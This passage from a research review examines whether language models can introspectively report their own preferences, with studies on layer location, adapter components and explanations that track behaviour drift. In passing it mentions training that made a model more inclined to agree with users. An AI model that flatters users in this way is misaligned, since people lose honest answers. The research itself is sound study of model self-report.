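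*Introspection Fine-Tuning* used a harder question, which of several sentences the researchers had tampered with. But in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that a simple classifier can be trained to find the altered sentence from the internal activity of OLMo 3 32B. With a strong injection, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time at an early stage of pretraining, when the model's own answers were still at chance. It also did better than chance on an untrained network. A model that answers correctly may therefore be using an obvious trace, which would not help it report a preference that leaves no such trace.

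The numerical ratings in *Don't Ask* (2026) are more like attribute weights. Models rated their own emotional states, and the ratings changed as expected when researchers altered the activity corresponding to those states. However, the rating for one emotion was often more closely related to the measured state for a different emotion than to the measured state for the emotion being rated. The same could happen with preferences. If researchers reduce the weight a model gives to sugar, its reported weight for sugar should fall and its reported weight for protein should stay the same.

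Nobody seems to have run such a test on a native preference, but Qwen3-4B's preference for the number 17 would be a good candidate. Huang and Liu found that setting one neuron to zero greatly increased how often the model chose 17. Researchers could make the same change and ask the model whether its favorite number is greater than 15. This would be better than asking for the number itself, because the change might make the model more likely to write "17" in any context.

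### Accurate reports can appear long after accurate choices

Atkinson and colleagues looked for internal differences between models that report their instilled preferences well and models that report them badly. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters and compared an early version with a late one from the same training run.

| Correlation | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
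|---|---|---|
| Target weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights estimated from choices and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model had mostly learned how to choose by the early version, but its reports became accurate only later. None of the training examples contained a report. Each step used 32 choices, so the early version had seen about 320 choices per character and the late one about 960. The GPT-4o models in Plunkett's study were trained on only 50 different choices per character.

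The delay shows that a model can act on a preference without being able to report it accurately, at least when it has to answer immediately. It doesn't show what further training changed. The reports might have begun to depend on the preferences, or the model might have stored a separate description of them.

This training run also isn't typical. The researchers tried 15 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest average of choice accuracy and report accuracy. When they repeated the work with Google's Gemma 4, reports became accurate in some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version, but this happened as the choices improved rather than after a delay. In the other runs, report accuracy stayed low.

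### Where the model stores a preference

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the layers before it. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. If a mechanism for putting preferences into words is in layer 38, it can't use information that the model first adds in layer 49.

To locate the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers, starting from the first layer in one test and from the last in another. They noted the layer at which the choices and reports matched the target weights only about half as well as before. This layer was five or six layers earlier in the late version than in the early version. They suggest that reports become accurate once the preferences are early enough in the network for existing mechanisms to put them into words. In Gemma 4, too, the preferences were in earlier layers in the run with accurate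 reports.

These differences could be a side effect of longer training, so the researchers also controlled the location directly by training adapters on only some of the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B. This model's reports had been inaccurate when they trained every layer.

| Layers with an adapter | Accuracy of reports |
|---|---|
| First 10, 15 or 20 | Much better than with all layers |
| Last 5, 10, 15 or 20 | About zero |
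| Last 25, 30 or 35 | Negative |

Forcing the model to store the preferences in early layers made its reports more accurate. The smaller number of trained weights can't explain this, because adapters limited to the last layers had just as few and didn't help. This is better evidence than the removal test, since the researchers controlled where the preferences were stored and accuracy changed with it.

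The negative scores also appeared in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with adapters on all layers. These models chose well but tended to give high numbers to features with low or negative weights. Because the target weights were random, reports with no information about them should have scored around zero. Some information about the preferences, or about the training behind them, must have influenced the reports, but in the wrong direction. So a report can contain information about a preference and still be inaccurate.

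Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the smaller models store their preferences only in late layers, in a form that leads to wrong reports.

### Shared components for choosing and reporting

If a model stores a preference and a description of it in separate places, choosing and reporting should rely on different components. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by training a small adapter for one new character on top of the early version of Qwen3-32B, and another for the same character on top of the late version. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version reported accurately.

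For each adapter, they estimated how much every component contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. If u and v are these two lists of scores, their similarity is

(u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

which is 1 when the components have the same relative importance for both tasks and 0 when the two lists are unrelated. For example, suppose an adapter has three components whose scores for choosing are 3, 1 and 0. If their scores for reporting are 2, 1 and 1, the similarity is 0.90. If they are 0, 1 and 3, it is only 0.10.

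The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.16 to 0.36. Layer 38 mattered most for reporting in both groups. For choosing, layer 38 mattered most in the accurate group and layer 49 in the inaccurate group. This fits the idea that the preferences in the inaccurate group formed at too late a layer for the model to report them.

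The scores only estimate what each component does, so the researchers checked them by switching components on and off. They ranked an adapter's components by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

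These results make it unlikely that the models that reported accurately stored their preferences and their descriptions entirely separately. Even so, the reports may not depend on the process of choosing. A model could store the number +80 for ceiling height and use it both to choose condos and to answer questions. This would be good enough for many purposes, because changing the stored number would change both the choices and the reports.

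The method also can't yet show whether an individual model's reports are grounded. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, and some models that reported accurately scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through a process unrelated to its preference. Across the 100 characters within the early version of the model, similarity correlated only weakly (0.20) with the accuracy of the reports.

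All of these tests used instilled preferences and depended on an adapter that contained little besides the preference. A native preference is spread through a model that does many other things. Choosing and reporting would share the components that read the prompt whether or not they shared the preference, so a high similarity score would be much weaker evidence that they share the preference.

The results affect how to read an earlier finding from the same study, that training on random preferences changed the models' choices but their reports didn't at first reflect the new preferences. This may not mean that the reports had never depended on the native preferences that guided the original choices. If the new preferences were in late layers, the models couldn't have reported them well in any case. The native preferences may have been in earlier layers, where the models could use them in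 their reports, but nobody has measured where they are.

### Reports that follow a change in behavior

Guo and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B's native tendency to change its answers when the prompt contains a hint. When this tendency drifted during training, the model's explanations usually matched the new behavior rather than the fixed labels, which described the original model.

The new behavior may just have been easier to explain. To check, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the changed model. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, no better than the changed model did at explaining the original. The changed model was better than the copy at explaining the changed model's behavior.

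The effect depends on how well the labels fit the model while it is training. In one experiment, the researchers made new labels from the model's current behavior at every step and replaced a fixed share of them with wrong answers. The model's explanations matched its current behavior better than its original behavior when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but matched neither well when 60% or fewer were correct.

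The 70% figure comes from one model on one task, with updates five times as large as in most of the other experiments, so it isn't a general rule. At the usual size, wrong labels did much less damage. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on labels that described Llama-3.1-8B, only 53% of which agreed with Qwen's own labels. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but the explanations still matched Qwen's current behavior better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's. Larger updates made the model's behavior drift further from the labels, yet its explanations followed the new behavior even more clearly. Guo and colleagues say their account of when this happens is incomplete.

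They also tested whether the explanations would still match the model's behavior as other training changed it. While learning to give explanations, the model was also trained on either real user conversations or unusually warm responses that made it more inclined to agree with users. The explanations changed to reflect the new behavior without any new labels. This would be useful to developers, who often change a model's behavior in ways they don't intend.

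In another test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions, such as how an invented system classifies an invented crystal. It received no example explanations for these questions, but it correctly explained the effect of a hint for 90.5% of them and for 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen.

The model may do this by silently working out its answer without the hint, as Binder's models may have done when they predicted their own responses. Its explanation would then stay accurate as its behavior changed. But this method would help little with reporting attribute weights, because the model could infer very little about the five weights from one silent choice between two cereals.

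Guo and colleagues looked for an internal connection between the model's answers and its explanations. They took two prompts with the same hint, only one of which led the model to change its answer, and copied the model's internal activity at one position from the first prompt into the second. They repeated this for many layers and positions. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on changes in behavior, whose explanations fitted the original model better, and 0.20 in the untrained model.

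The explanation also has to state the answer that the model would give without the hint, and the evidence for this part is weaker. The two effects were related when the researchers copied activity from one prompt to the other, but not when they copied it in the reverse direction. They can't explain the difference. If the model explains itself by working out what it would have answered without the hint, one would expect a clear connection here.

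### A stricter standard for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that a report can depend on an internal state without being introspection. Every output of a language model depends on its internal activity. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would say it is introspecting about that representation.

They therefore require the report to use information that isn't available from the input alone, which is a form of privileged access, and to come from a representation *about* the model's own state. They compare this with a feature of some programming languages that lets a program not only use the values in its memory but also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

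An accurate report can't show whether a model represents its internal activity as its own. Suppose that injecting a concept strengthens a model's internal activity, and that strong activity directly raises the probability of the words "my activations were altered". The model would detect injections reliably, and its reports would depend on them, but it would not represent the activity as its own.

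Singh and colleagues think Plunkett's experiments leave open whether the models have such a representation, because a model can look up a stored fact about itself the same way it looks up a fact about anything else.

The later studies don't clearly show one either. Atkinson's models may use one stored number for choosing and reporting without representing it as their own preference. Guo's models may work out an answer and repeat it, and Guo and colleagues say they do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) locates injected signals from known positions and finds that the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before answering. The paper calls this support for a "functional metacognitive interpretation". But the signals were artificial, and a preference is much less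 distinct.

Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for the kind of representation they want, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest the evidence would be better if a model's representation of "I am giving a lot of weight to price" applied to condos as well as cereals. The model should also use this representation for something besides reporting the preference, such as warning a user that its recommendation depends heavily on price. Finally, researchers should be able to separate the representation from the price itself, so that it is absent when the prompt mentions a high price that the model ignores.

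Much of the practical value of self-reports doesn't require any of this. A doctor who asks whether a patient's suggestion influenced a model's diagnosis doesn't need the model to represent that influence as its own. Some philosophers think people also know their own minds largely by inference, using the methods they use to understand others. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily meet this weaker definition, and direct their criticism at claims about the stronger one. Lindsey says a model's ability to infer its state from its earlier outputs is useful in practice, but he doesn't count it as introspection.

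The stricter standard could still matter for transfer. If a model learns a separate connection between each kind of process and the words for it, training it to report attribute weights will improve those reports and little else. A general ability to represent its own processing might also help it report the influence of a hint or a user's opinion. Researchers could test for this ability by training a model to report attribute weights, changing a different kind of process inside it, and checking whether its reports about that process change to match.

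Rubin and colleagues cite a promising approach to the narrower problem of grounding. Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on other signals that usually occur with it. The models did this less after training on examples in which researchers had changed the signal. In Plunkett's setting, the equivalent would be changing a character's weights inside the model and training the model to report the new values. A model that relied on a stored description would get these examples wrong.
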